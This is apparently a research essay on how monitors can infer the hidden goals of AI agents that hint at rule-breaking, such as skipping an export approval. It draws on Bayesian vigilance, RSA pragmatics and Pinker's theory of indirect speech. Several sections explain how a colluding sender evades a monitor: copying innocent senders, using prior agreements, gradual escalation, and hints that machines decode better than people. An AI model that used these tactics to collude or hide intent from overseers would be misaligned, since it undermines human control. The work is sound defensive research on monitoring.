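Monitors often know something about a sender's incentives, such as whether its operator scores it on exports delivered. Motivational vigilance means adjusting how much one believes a speaker based on the speaker's incentives and good or ill will. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) proposed a Bayesian model of it in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tests a later version of the model on people.

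In this model, the speaker cares about what the listener does. Let R_L(a) be the listener's reward if the listener takes action a, and R_S(a) the speaker's. The speaker values the action at

R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a wholly selfish speaker to 1 for a wholly altruistic one. The speaker then chooses words for the actions they are likely to produce:

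S1(u | R_L, R_S, λ) ∝ exp(α × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u))

Here π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener takes action a after hearing u, and the sum runs over all the possible actions. A vigilant listener reasons backwards to find out how good the action really is:

L1(R_L | u) ∝ S1(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

A listener who already knows the speaker's reward and benevolence can use those values and drop the last two terms.

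For example, suppose a speaker can recommend a new credit card or an ordinary one. The new card is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the listener, and the ordinary card 0.5. The naive listener takes whichever card the speaker recommends, and α is 4. If the speaker weighs both parties equally (λ = 0.5) and gets no bonus, a recommendation raises the probability that the new card is good from 0.5 to 0.73. If the speaker gets a bonus worth 1 for recommending the new card, the probability rises only to 0.57. The bonus "explains away" the recommendation, because the speaker would probably have recommended the new card even if it were bad. A more benevolent speaker (λ = 0.9) is less sensitive to the bonus, so the probability is only slightly lower with it (0.82) than without it (0.86).

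The first experiment tested these predictions on 626 adults in the United States. Each read about advice on a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card case, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would get a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how good the card was for each of the 16 combinations. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the experimenters used these ratings as inputs to the model.

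Larger bonuses made people trust the advice less, but this effect was weaker when advisers seemed to care about the people they advised. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average human judgement at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. The predictions fitted individual people's judgements less closely, with a median correlation of 0.74.

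Such high correlations are less impressive than they look, because a crude rule did just as well. The rule subtracts the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence and has no parameters to fit. It explained 31.9% of the variance in individual answers, compared with 31.7% for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model better predicted how much each increase in the bonus mattered for different advisers, but a monitor's designer could reasonably choose the crude rule based on this experiment alone.

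The second experiment separated the two by giving 555 people similar stories in which the adviser's reward was aligned with the listener's. The adviser and the listener now split the referral bonus equally. High-quality houses whose owners needed to sell urgently carried both a large commission and a steep discount. Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The model represents this alignment with a correlation ρ between the two rewards. When ρ is 0, the adviser's reward gives no information about the listener's, and when it is 1, whatever is good for the adviser is good for the listener.

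In this experiment, larger incentives made people trust the advice more, as the model predicts. Its predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.96 in all three scenarios. The crude rule, under which every incentive is still a reason for doubt, had correlations of −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49. Reversing the rule's sign would make these correlations positive, but the rule would then fail in the first experiment. People could still be switching between simple rules depending on the situation, but they would need some way of telling which situation they were in.

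The experimenters explained to these participants how the rewards went together and excluded 83 people who didn't understand. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, found people much less adept when they had to work out the informant's strategy themselves. Participants guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. With a helpful informant, they came close to the Bayesian ideal. They usually noticed when an informant was unhelpful, but they struggled to identify misleading strategies and respond to them, even though the informants couldn't lie. They tended to assume helpful intent unless they got explicit feedback to the contrary, and even then they didn't adjust as much as they should have. So a Bayesian model may be a better guide to how a monitor should reason than to how its human reviewers will. Language models are the other likely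 reviewers, and Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) have tested them for the same kind of vigilance.

A monitor should consider whose rewards align with the sender's. Suppose an operator scores both the sender and the receiver on exports delivered. The receiver then has little reason to distrust a suggestion to hurry, just as participants had little reason to distrust an adviser who would split the bonus. But the organisation that added the approval step may lose if the export goes out early. The monitor should therefore use the organisation's reward for R_L, even though the message is addressed to the receiver.

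Participants in both experiments knew the adviser's incentive and judged the product, whereas a monitor usually needs to infer the motive from the message. The same equations can also be used to infer the motive. In the credit card example, if the speaker gets the bonus and the listener learns that the new card is bad, the recommendation is 3.7 times as probable from the speaker with λ = 0.5 as from the one with λ = 0.9. But neither experiment tested whether this inference is reliable.

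### Speakers who don't know whether the listener agrees

A sender might also hint because it doesn't know how the receiver would react to an open request. The model by Achimova and colleagues represents this kind of uncertainty in ordinary conversation. The speaker wants to express an opinion but also to avoid a clash with the listener:

utility(u) = −γ × gap(own opinion, u) − (1 − γ) × expected gap(listener's opinion, u)

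Each gap measures how far an opinion is from the one the words literally express, counting both what the opinion is and how firmly someone holds it. Since the speaker doesn't know the listener's opinion, the second gap is an average over the opinions the listener might hold. A speaker with γ = 1 cares only about expressing its own view. At lower values of γ, a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but expects the listener to hate it will tend to choose a milder word, such as "interesting".

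In one simulation with γ = 0.8, Alex calls the election results "terrible" and Bo replies that they are "decent". The model gives a 42% probability that Bo is strongly positive about them. If Alex had called them "amazing" and Bo had given the same reply, the probability would be 16%. When Achimova and colleagues set γ to 1, Alex's comment no longer affected the inference, which depends on assuming that Bo has a reason to hold back.

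Two of their experiments tested this on people. In one, 91 participants chose words for a speaker with a given opinion and goal. They chose indirect words more often when the listener disagreed and the speaker wanted to avoid conflict. However, the range of plausible effects was wide and only just excluded zero. Speakers who wanted only to avoid conflict were no more indirect than those who also wanted to share their opinion, which the model had not predicted. In the other experiment, 274 participants read short dialogues and judged what the second speaker really thought. As predicted, participants judged the second speaker's opinion to be less positive when the first speaker's statement was more positive.

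An agent that wants a rule broken has a similar reason to start with a hint, since it may not know whether the receiver would go along. The remark about the client lets the receiver show its attitude first. In this model, speakers become more direct as they grow more confident that the listener agrees. A monitor that follows the whole exchange could therefore look for a sender that hints first, then asks more openly once the receiver seems willing. This pattern is only a prediction, because the experiments covered opinions on public issues and participants knew what the speakers were trying to do.

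### The export message when asking openly is costly

We can now give the sender of the export message a reason to avoid the open request. We keep the same two goals and three messages as before and only add a penalty of ln 4 (about 1.39) to the open request for the risk of exposure. A driver thinking of offering a police officer a bribe weighs a similar risk.

In the speaker formula, with α at 1, a cost of ln 4 divides a message's weight by 4. This lowers the open request's weight to 1/4 from 1, the weight it would have had because L0 assigns probability 1 to its meaning. The remark's weight stays at 1/2. A sender who wants the export run therefore makes the remark with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The probabilities for a sender who wants the status are unchanged, so the full set is as follows.

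| Message | Sender wants the status | Sender wants the export run |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the approval | 2/3 | 0 |
| Remark about the client | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Open request | 0 | 1/3 |

The likelihood ratio for the remark is 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2. If both goals started out equally likely, the remark raises the probability that the sender wants the export to run from 1/2 to 2/3. The same remark had a ratio of 1 in the cooperative model. It is evidence here because the monitor knows that one of the two possible senders has a reason to avoid plain speech.

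The size of the ratio depends on assumptions that the modeller has to defend. In this example, with α at 1, the ratio rises from 1 towards a maximum of 3 as the cost of the open request rises from zero. The maximum is 3 because innocent senders make the remark a third of the time. If we keep the cost at ln 4 and raise α from 1 to 4, the ratio rises from 2 to 16 because both senders choose their best message much more consistently.

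Innocent senders may also have reasons to avoid plain speech. If asking about the approval seems like nagging, and this also lowers the utility of asking by ln 4, a sender who wants the status will make the remark two-thirds of the time too. The ratio then falls back to 1. Hinting is evidence of a hidden goal only if senders with that goal have more reason to hint than others do.

### A sender who copies innocent senders

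Some senders will try to defeat this reasoning. Let Q(u) be the probability that an innocent sender in a given situation writes message u. Suppose that a sender with the suspected goal copies innocent senders exactly, so that it also writes each message with probability Q(u). By Bayes' rule, after any message,

P(goal | u) = P(goal) × Q(u) ÷ [P(goal) × Q(u) + P(no goal) × Q(u)] = P(goal)

Q(u) cancels, so the likelihood ratio is one for every message and the monitor's posterior equals its prior. More computing power or a deeper model of the sender won't help, because the message contains no evidence about the sender's goal. A longer conversation won't help either if the sender copies the pattern of whole conversations.

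*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) describes a logical counterpart to this limit. It considers speakers whose lies depend on the truth in a regular way. A listener who knows the pattern can narrow the truth down to the states that would have led the speaker to make a given claim. If every state would have led to the same claim, the listener learns nothing about the state from hearing it.

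Exact copying makes it harder for the sender to convey its goal. In the export example, an innocent sender asks about the approval two-thirds of the time, makes the remark one-third of the time and never makes the open request. A sender who copies this has to ask about the approval just as often, which does nothing to convey its goal. If the receiver takes words literally, the average probability it gives to the sender's real goal is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 with copying and 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 without it. Copying therefore reduces that probability by three-quarters.

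If the receiver reasons as well as the monitor, sees the same messages and starts with the same beliefs, the ratio is one for the receiver too, and it learns nothing about what the sender wants. So the sender can't use words alone to reveal its goal to such a receiver while hiding it from the monitor.

A sender can get around this in two main ways. The sender and receiver can share something the monitor lacks, such as an earlier agreement that mentioning a client means "go ahead", as in Grice's example of two adults talking in front of a child. Or the sender can choose a message that works even if the receiver doesn't recognise the goal behind it. A receiver that believes a client is waiting may hurry for innocent reasons. The sender then gets what it wants, and even a monitor that knows everything the receiver knows can't tell from the words that the sender intended this.

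Even so, a sender that copies innocent senders has to match them on everything the monitor can check. If innocent senders mention waiting clients only when clients are waiting, the copier has to do the same and can't invent one. It also has to know how innocent senders behave in each situation, and a monitor with access to everyone's messages may know this better.

Evidence from small deviations in how often a sender uses each message accumulates over time. Suppose a sender gives up open requests entirely but makes the remark two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and asks the question the rest of the time. If the messages are independent, the evidence against this sender reaches 20 to 1 after about 13 messages on average. For a more careful sender who makes the remark 40% of the time, it takes about 300. The monitor has to keep a record of each sender to use this evidence. If it judges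 every message separately, the careful sender's remark has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, however many times the sender repeats it.

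## The case for letting language models judge what was meant

The calculations for the export message depended on short, hand-written lists of goals and messages. Nobody can write such lists for everything an agent might say, so a natural response is to give the text to a language model and ask what the sender meant.

Language models learn from a lot of human writing, much of it indirect. A good one can take into account that clients dislike waiting, and that people hint when an open request would be awkward, without a modeller specifying either fact. The same prompt also works for messages about an export, an invoice or a job reference, which matters for a monitor that must read everything an organisation's agents send.

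*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this breadth of knowledge with a party game. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a short clue, and the listener uses the clue to guess the number. For a target of 70 between hot (0) and cold (100), one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76. Someone building an RSA model of this game by hand would have to specify where "early winter" falls between hot and cold, where "Big Mac" falls between messy food and clean food, and so on for every clue a speaker might think of. Across 100 such problems, the largest language models came close to human accuracy with a prompt that asked only for the number.

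Language models can also write the lists that RSA needs. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026), people rated possible interpretations of indirect remarks. They found the ones a language model proposed about as natural as the ones the researchers wrote.

A monitor can therefore use a language model either to interpret a message or to supply the parts of a Bayesian calculation that people find hard to write down.

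### Asking for an interpretation

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested whether models understand implied meanings better when the prompt first explains a theory of pragmatics. One prompt summarised Grice's cooperative principle and maxims. Another summarised relevance theory, a later account in which an utterance is more relevant the more it affects the listener's thoughts and the less effort it takes to process. Both told the model to reason using the theory before answering. Of two comparison prompts, one asked for the answer alone and the other asked the model to think step by step. The 520 multiple-choice questions covered polite lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and replies that break Grice's maxims.

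In every model, the Grice prompt scored 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points higher than the better of the two comparison prompts. The relevance prompt helped all but one model. In one question, Samantha calls her fiancé innocent and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." GPT-4o missed the father's sarcasm with both comparison prompts but caught it with all the theory prompts.

To check whether any official-sounding instruction would have helped, Sato and colleagues told the models to reason using graph theory, or using an invented "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", in which meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are. None of these controls did better than the full summaries. However, naming Grice's theory or relevance theory without summarizing it gained only 1 to 3 points in larger models, and naming the invented theory often gained more. So the content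 of the summaries seems to help, but there is little reason to think that the names alone lead a model to use what it has learned about pragmatics.

The gains also varied by type of question. They were largest for irony, and smaller but consistent for indirect requests, which are closest to the export message. Scores on polite lies did not improve consistently. This is roughly what we should expect, since Grice's theory explains what a speaker intends the listener to work out, and explains much less about what a speaker is hiding.

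*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related prompt that asks the model to consider what else the speaker could have said. For GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompting for pragmatic reasoning could bring the models' impressions of a speaker closer to people's.

In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) went further and told models what kind of implicature to expect. They wrote 30 messages that each implied a question, implied a request for guidance or expressed a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" implies a request for help. Five models replied to each message, with and without a short definition of its type. On five-point scales, 84 participants rated the replies written with the definition as more relevant and of higher quality. For implied requests for guidance, the gains were about 0.25 points in relevance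 and 0.40 in quality. In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the definition 67.6% of the time. These pairs came from cases where the earlier ratings differed sharply, so the figure probably doesn't apply to replies in general.

This result is useful for designing assistants, but it doesn't test a monitor, because the prompt gave the model what a monitor has to work out. It does suggest that a receiver will respond more fully to a hint it recognises as a request. Better pragmatic understanding could therefore make hints between agents more effective as well as easier to detect.

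### Translating the text into a formal model

In the second approach, the language model can do as little as translate. Ying, Collins and colleagues built one such system in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023). It reads about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of her, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south, and the system has to infer which trophy she wants.

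NIPE first has GPT-3.5 translate each sentence into code, using two or three examples as a guide. Sentences about the layout become constraints on a map. Sentences about the rules, such as which keys open which doors, become definitions in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. Sentences about Alice become moves or subgoals. The system discards any code that fails to run and draws a map that satisfies the constraints.

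A planning algorithm then finds the cheapest route to each trophy. Each trophy's prior is proportional to 1 ÷ the cost of reaching it, so nearer trophies start out more likely. The system assumes that Alice usually takes efficient steps:

π(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal if she starts with that action)

Here β sets how reliably she picks the option that takes the least effort, much as α does in RSA. NIPE then combines each trophy's prior with the probabilities of her steps, as in the maze studies.

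For example, we can set β to 1 and let Alice step in any of four directions, or stop once she reaches the trophy she wants. The priors are 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. After three steps south, the probability is 0.62 for silver and 0.37 for bronze. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy, which she would be unlikely to do if she wanted it, so the probability of bronze rises to 0.83. People also thought she wanted bronze, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured silver when asked directly.

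Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the average ratings from 46 people, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. When the rule was that a key opened only doors of a different colour, GPT-4's correlation was close to zero. The GPT models were from early 2023 and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the gap is probably much smaller now.

The design's main weakness, which newer models don't remove, is that the translation itself isn't Bayesian. If GPT-3.5 turned "a different colour" into "the same colour", the rest of the system would calculate an exact posterior for the wrong game. NIPE also treats every sentence as true. That suits a neutral narrator describing Alice, but in the export case the sentences come from the sender. A monitor built this way would record as fact that the client is waiting, even though the only evidence is that the sender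 wrote it.

### Asking the model for the probabilities

Other systems keep the structure of RSA and get the numbers from a language model. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, did this for irony, which plain RSA can't handle. Once the literal listener L0 has ruled a meaning out, no later step can bring it back. So if someone looks out at a blizzard and says "The weather is amazing", plain RSA has to conclude that they like blizzards. (RSA)² adds a variable r for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal or ironic. It works out the probable meaning m under each strategy and then takes a weighted average:

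L1(m | u) = Σ L1(m | u, r) × P(r | u)

In the version that uses language models, a small model, Mistral-7B, answers multiple-choice questions about the likely meanings and strategies, and the system records the probability of each option. Another small model, Llama-8B, writes 50 other remarks the speaker could have made. The test had 25 ironic stories and 25 sincere ones. In one ironic story, a teacher says of a pupil who has just done badly in an exam, "This one is really sharp."

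The average probability of the correct meaning rose from 0.73 for Mistral alone to 0.85 for the best version of (RSA)². On the ironic stories it rose from 0.48 to more than 0.8, but on the sincere ones it fell from 0.95 to 0.77. Mistral overestimated the probability of irony, giving the literal strategy an average probability of only 0.55 when the speaker was sincere. A monitor that treated hinting as a strategy could similarly catch more hints but also find hidden requests in plain status reports. Since most messages are presumably innocent, the harm from these false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit of catching more hints.

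The best version also left out the step where the listener reasons about the speaker. In the version that included this step, replacing Mistral's estimates of how plausible each meaning was beforehand with equal probabilities cut the score from 0.84 to 0.51. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues concluded that most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from those estimates rather than the RSA reasoning. They attribute this to the alternative utterances, many of which stated the intended meaning bluntly, such as "Her scores were well below average", so considering what else the teacher could have said did little to narrow the possibilities.

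*On the Same Wavelength?* compares direct prompting, step-by-step reasoning and RSA in the clue game. Step-by-step reasoning helped the models guess numbers, but RSA did not significantly improve their accuracy. One likely reason is that the models put nearly all their probability on a few numbers, while people spread their guesses more widely, so Bayes' rule had little to adjust. Another is that models reasoning step by step often considered alternative clues without RSA.

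RSA was much more useful for choosing clues. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the target on average, depending on who wrote the clue. Qwen3 32B, an open model, served as both a speaker and a listener.

| Source of the clue | Error when people guessed | Error when Qwen3 32B guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, asked directly | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Qwen3, asked directly, with RSA | 11.92 | 7.66 |
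| Qwen3, step by step | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Qwen3, step by step, with RSA | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

People did best with clues written by other people, but Qwen3 did better with its own RSA clues, probably because the RSA speaker chose them by predicting how a language model would interpret them. If an agent chose its hints this way, another agent might understand them better than a human reviewer would.

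Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that extra structure doesn't always help. Their system checks a remark against Grice's maxims, picks the most plausible violation, generates four interpretations that might explain it, and votes on which available answer they best support. This was more accurate than asking a single question for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, but not for GPT-4o. If accuracy on ordinary implicature were all that mattered, a monitor built on a strong model should probably just ask the model directly what was meant.

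### Allowing for a deceptive speaker

The speakers in these tests had nothing to hide, except for those telling polite lies. Madhyastha's *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) extends RSA to false claims in the news. Its language-model version allows for honest, deceptive and general speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplies the estimates, for example by briefly describing how reliable a source tends to be on the topic and generating similar claims that a typical reader might remember.

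Across 50 fact-checked political statements, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 87% of the time, compared with 70% for a version built on hand-chosen features, such as emotional words and the speaker's record. Average belief in the false statements fell from 0.45 to 0.28, while belief in the true ones hardly changed.

Madhyastha describes this as work in progress, and it isn't yet good evidence that modelling deceptive speakers helps. The comparison doesn't include Gemini answering directly or a version without the speaker types. Gemini may also have seen some of the fact-checkers' verdicts in training.

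A larger test, using the hand-chosen features, compared readers that reason to different depths. The shallowest takes a claim at face value, the next accounts for why someone would say it, and the deepest also accounts for what the speaker wants people to think others believe. On 427 claims about what somebody else had said, the average error was 0.45 for the shallowest reader, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.34 for the deepest. The middle reader did worst because it treated a senator's endorsement of a claim as mild support, without considering whether the senator was being deceptive. A monitor that only partly models its speakers could therefore do worse than one that doesn't model them at all. On plain claims, the deepest reader did slightly worse than the other two.

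### Whether the formal guarantees survive

Bayes' rule guarantees a correct posterior only if the prior and the likelihoods are correct. It also keeps a reasoner's probabilities consistent with one another. A language model's estimates may be neither correct nor consistent.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows that probabilities collected from a model in separate conversations can be open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the sender wants the export run, and in another conversation gives 0.6 that the sender doesn't. Someone who trusted both answers would pay 60 cents for each of two one-dollar bets, only one of which can win, and would lose 20 cents whatever the sender wanted. The models also updated poorly on new evidence. In both test environments, the probability they gave to the truth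 ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who chose its own experiments. More encouragingly, Imran and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable models update more consistently, though they tested only models with no training beyond pretraining.

A combined system avoids part of this problem because ordinary code applies Bayes' rule. But (RSA)² gets its estimates of meanings and strategies from separate prompts, and nothing ensures that those estimates are consistent with each other. The code then scales the results to add up to one, which hides any inconsistency.

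Small errors also build up over a long record. Suppose an innocent sender's messages each have a true likelihood ratio of 1, but the language model estimates each at 1.2. If the monitor starts with a 1% suspicion and treats the messages as independent, its suspicion reaches 6% after 10 messages and 49% after 25. The previous section relied on collecting more messages to catch a careful sender, but here doing so makes a false accusation more likely. The monitor would also report evidence against a sender that copies innocent senders exactly, even though that sender's messages contain none.

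NIPE keeps more of the guarantees than (RSA)², because GPT-3.5 never supplies a probability. The posterior is right if the code describes the situation correctly and people choose their actions roughly as the model assumes.

### What an auditor can inspect

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a monitor flagged the export message. If the monitor only prompted a language model, the auditor has the prompt, the answer and whatever reasoning the model wrote out. The auditor can change a detail, for example by removing the client, and see whether the answer changes. This is a good test of which details affect the answer, but it doesn't show how the model weighed them.

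Combined systems give an auditor more to examine than a language model's direct answer does. With NIPE, an auditor can read the code, check that each rule is correct and add a goal that the designers forgot. With (RSA)², the researchers could trace the errors on sincere stories to a single estimate, the probability that the speaker was being literal. A direct answer would have shown only that the model got the stories wrong. It is still unclear why Mistral's estimate was so low, but a designer would know which part to fix.

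An intermediate step can be easy to read and still explain little. When Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the maxim-checking step with GPT-3.5, the model marked almost every maxim as violated, far more than people did. On average across the language models, their system still did better than asking a single question when they removed the maxims or replaced them with irrelevant statements such as "the answer is relevant to building a house". An auditor who read that a message had violated the maxim of relevance could easily mistake this for the reason behind the verdict. The source descriptions in Madhyastha's system are also readable, but the probabilities of truth attached to them averaged 0.42 for true statements and 0.43 for false ones. Madhyastha attributes this to the dataset, in which most speakers have mixed records.

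*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) points out that RSA separates literal from implied meaning by design, whereas language models learn pragmatic behaviour directly from data. This separation could help an auditor see how much of a verdict came from the words themselves, but it partly disappears when a language model plays the literal listener. In that role, Mistral gave the ironic meaning an average probability of 0.48 on the ironic stories, whereas a truly literal listener would have given it zero.

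These results favour splitting the analysis of the export message between a language model and ordinary code. The model would propose possible goals for the sender and other messages it could have sent, which models seem to do well, and an auditor could read and correct both lists. The probabilities would come from the messages of agents with known goals, as in the earlier remedy for RSA's human weights, and the code would do the arithmetic. This method would still miss any goal that nobody has thought to test.

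## The case that deniable messages defeat judgement by content

Both approaches so far try to improve a monitor's interpretation of a message. Sceptics reply that a monitor often can't act on a message even when it interprets it correctly. Suppose a monitor correctly concludes that the sender of the export message wants the approval skipped. The sender can still answer that it was only reporting the status, and plenty of innocent senders have written the same words for that reason. According to the sceptics, speakers choose such words because they can deny the meaning even when the listener has understood it.

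### The driver and the two officers

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the best-known version of this argument. It seeks to explain why people hint even though hints are inefficient and easy to misunderstand. Its main example is a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and would take it or honest and would make an arrest.

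The driver can stay silent, make an open offer ("If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50") or hint that it might be best to take care of things here. The table shows what happens in each case, using invented costs of $50 for the bribe, $200 for the ticket and $2,000 for an arrest. The last column assumes that half of all officers are honest.

| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
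|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Ticket (200) | Ticket (200) | 200 |
| Offer a bribe openly | Driver goes free (50) | Arrest (2,000) | 1,025 |
| Hint at a bribe | Driver goes free (50) | Ticket (200) | 125 |

The driver does best by hinting because the honest officer responds to a hint with an ordinary ticket. Pinker and colleagues assume that this officer recognises the hint as a bribe. The officer writes a ticket anyway, because the wording is too ambiguous for a prosecutor to prove the driver's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

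### When a hint pays

The theory gives the driver's expected cost, y, as

y = q × [c2 × Lh(d) + c1 × (1 − Lh(d))] + (1 − q) × [c0 × Lc(d) + c1 × (1 − Lc(d))]

Here q is the share of honest officers, c0 is the cost of the bribe, c1 the cost of the ticket and c2 the cost of an arrest. The bribe must cost less than the ticket, or nobody would offer a bribe, and an arrest must cost more than the ticket, or offering a bribe would always be worth trying.

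The variable d is the directness of the driver's words, from 0 for silence to 1 for an explicit offer. It depends on how many readings the words have and what proportion of those readings amount to a bribe. Telling the officer that you have learned your lesson is very indirect, and asking whether there is a way to settle the matter here is more direct. Lh(d) is the probability that an honest officer treats the words as a bribe and makes an arrest. Lc(d) is the probability that a corrupt officer treats them as a bribe and accepts. An officer who neither makes an arrest nor accepts a bribe writes a ticket, so c1 appears in both brackets.

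Suppose first that both kinds of officer follow the same rule, and that their probability of acting, p, rises in a straight line from 0 at silence to 1 at an explicit offer. With the invented costs and half the officers honest, the formula becomes

y = 0.5 × [2,000p + 200(1 − p)] + 0.5 × [50p + 200(1 − p)] = 200 + 825p

Every increase in directness raises the cost, so the driver should stay silent. If only one officer in 20 were honest, the formula would become y = 200 − 52.5p, and the driver should make an open offer. Silence and an open offer cost the same when q = (c1 − c0) ÷ (c2 − c0), which is about 7.7% here. Hinting is never the best choice on either side of that threshold, because a hint that officers act on half the time costs halfway between silence and an open offer. This holds even if the cost doesn't change linearly with directness. As long as the officers share a rule, directness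 affects the cost only through p, and one of the two extremes is at least as good as any hint.

A hint helps when the honest officer needs more evidence to act than the corrupt one does. In the simplest case, each officer acts only on remarks above a threshold of directness, and the corrupt officer's threshold is lower. For a remark between the two thresholds, Lc(d) is 1 and Lh(d) is 0, so y = 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = 125, as in the table. Pinker and colleagues show that smoother rules can produce the same result.

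It isn't enough for the corrupt officer to be slightly quicker to act. Rearranging the formula shows that a hint beats silence only if

(1 − q) × (c1 − c0) × Lc(d) > q × (c2 − c1) × Lh(d)

The left side is the expected saving from corrupt officers, and the right side is the expected extra cost from honest ones. With the invented numbers, the driver gains by hinting only if a corrupt officer is more than 12 times as likely to act on the hint as an honest one. So if honest officers arrested one hinting driver in every 12, the driver would gain nothing on average, even if every corrupt officer accepted. The threshold is this low because an arrest costs 2,000. If it cost 400, honest officers would have to arrest three hinting drivers in every four to cancel the gain.

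Under this theory, a monitor therefore has more options than sceptics sometimes suggest. An organisation that penalises a small share of hints might deter most of them if the penalty is large and its agents respond to the expected penalty. But it would sometimes also penalise innocent agents who use the same words.

This drawback is also why the honest officer hesitates. Some innocent drivers make the same remarks, and a failed arrest could expose the officer to a charge of false arrest and the police department to damages. A corrupt officer runs different risks, such as a sting operation, so the two officers' rules are unlikely to match. Something similar probably holds for the export message. A receiver willing to help doesn't have to prove anything, so it can run the export as soon as it suspects the sender wants it, but the monitor may have to justify its decision to the people whose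 work it interrupts.

A driver can also offer a bribe gradually, first apologising, then praising the police, then asking about a contribution to their benevolent association, while watching how the officer reacts at each step. A sender might similarly hint at a request to another agent before making it openly.

### Hints when no one risks a fine

People also hint when the law isn't involved. *Gourmet* magazine once sent a restaurant critic to bribe his way to a table without a reservation. He risked nothing worse than a refusal, but the prospect made him very anxious, and he fell back on lines such as "I hope you can fit us in".

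To explain this, Pinker and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships fall into a few types, each with its own rules about who gets what. In a dominance relationship one person defers to the other, in a communal one people share freely, and in a reciprocal one they trade favours. A maître d' normally has a kind of dominance over diners because he assigns tables as he pleases. A diner who offers him a bribe is treating him as a trading partner instead. If he doesn't accept the change, both people feel awkward, and this replaces the arrest in the payoff table. A hint avoids the awkwardness because its literal words still fit the old relationship.

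Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, found that this differs from ordinary politeness. They asked 114 people how likely fictional characters would be to use each of five wordings, from blunt to very indirect. In one scenario, a new employee at a finance firm needed a colleague's help with a difficult analysis. Lee and Pinker varied whether the colleague was senior, whether the two knew each other well, and whether the help would take minutes or hours. These changes affected how polite people expected the request to be but didn't lead them to expect hints, whereas scenarios involving bribes, threats and seduction did.

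The result counts against Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, in which deniable hints are the most polite way to make a request. A conventional request such as "Can you run the export?" is polite, but nobody could deny it is a request. One of the very indirect wordings in the finance scenario was a complaint about probably missing a deadline, which is much like mentioning a waiting client. If people rarely ask for ordinary favours this way, such a hint is better evidence of a risky request than politeness is.

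However, the participants judged what fictional people would say, and only a record of AI agents' messages could show how often innocent agents hint this way.

### Why an obvious hint still differs from an open request

Few adults would misunderstand an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings, yet such an obvious hint still feels less awkward than an open proposition. Uncertainty about what the speaker meant can't explain this, because there is hardly any.

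Pinker and colleagues suggest that people think of language as a digital medium, in which a speaker either has or hasn't said something. People treat an open statement as certain, and a hint as slightly less than certain even when its intended meaning is 99% probable. When they need to coordinate, they tend to settle on whatever stands out, and certainty stands out in a way that a 99% probability doesn't. Without that certainty, the listener gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt, so the deniability "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible".

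A hint is also more likely than an open statement to lose its meaning when retold, because it depends on context. A monitor's log records the exact words of the export message but may not record what each agent knew when it read them. If the monitor flags the message to a reviewer, who passes it to a manager, the manager may see only a harmless line about a client. Storing the state of the approval queue and each agent's instructions with the message would reduce this loss of context.

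The theory's last component is common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the boy who shouts that the emperor is naked tells the crowd only what they can already see. But now everyone knows that everyone else knows, so they can challenge the emperor together.

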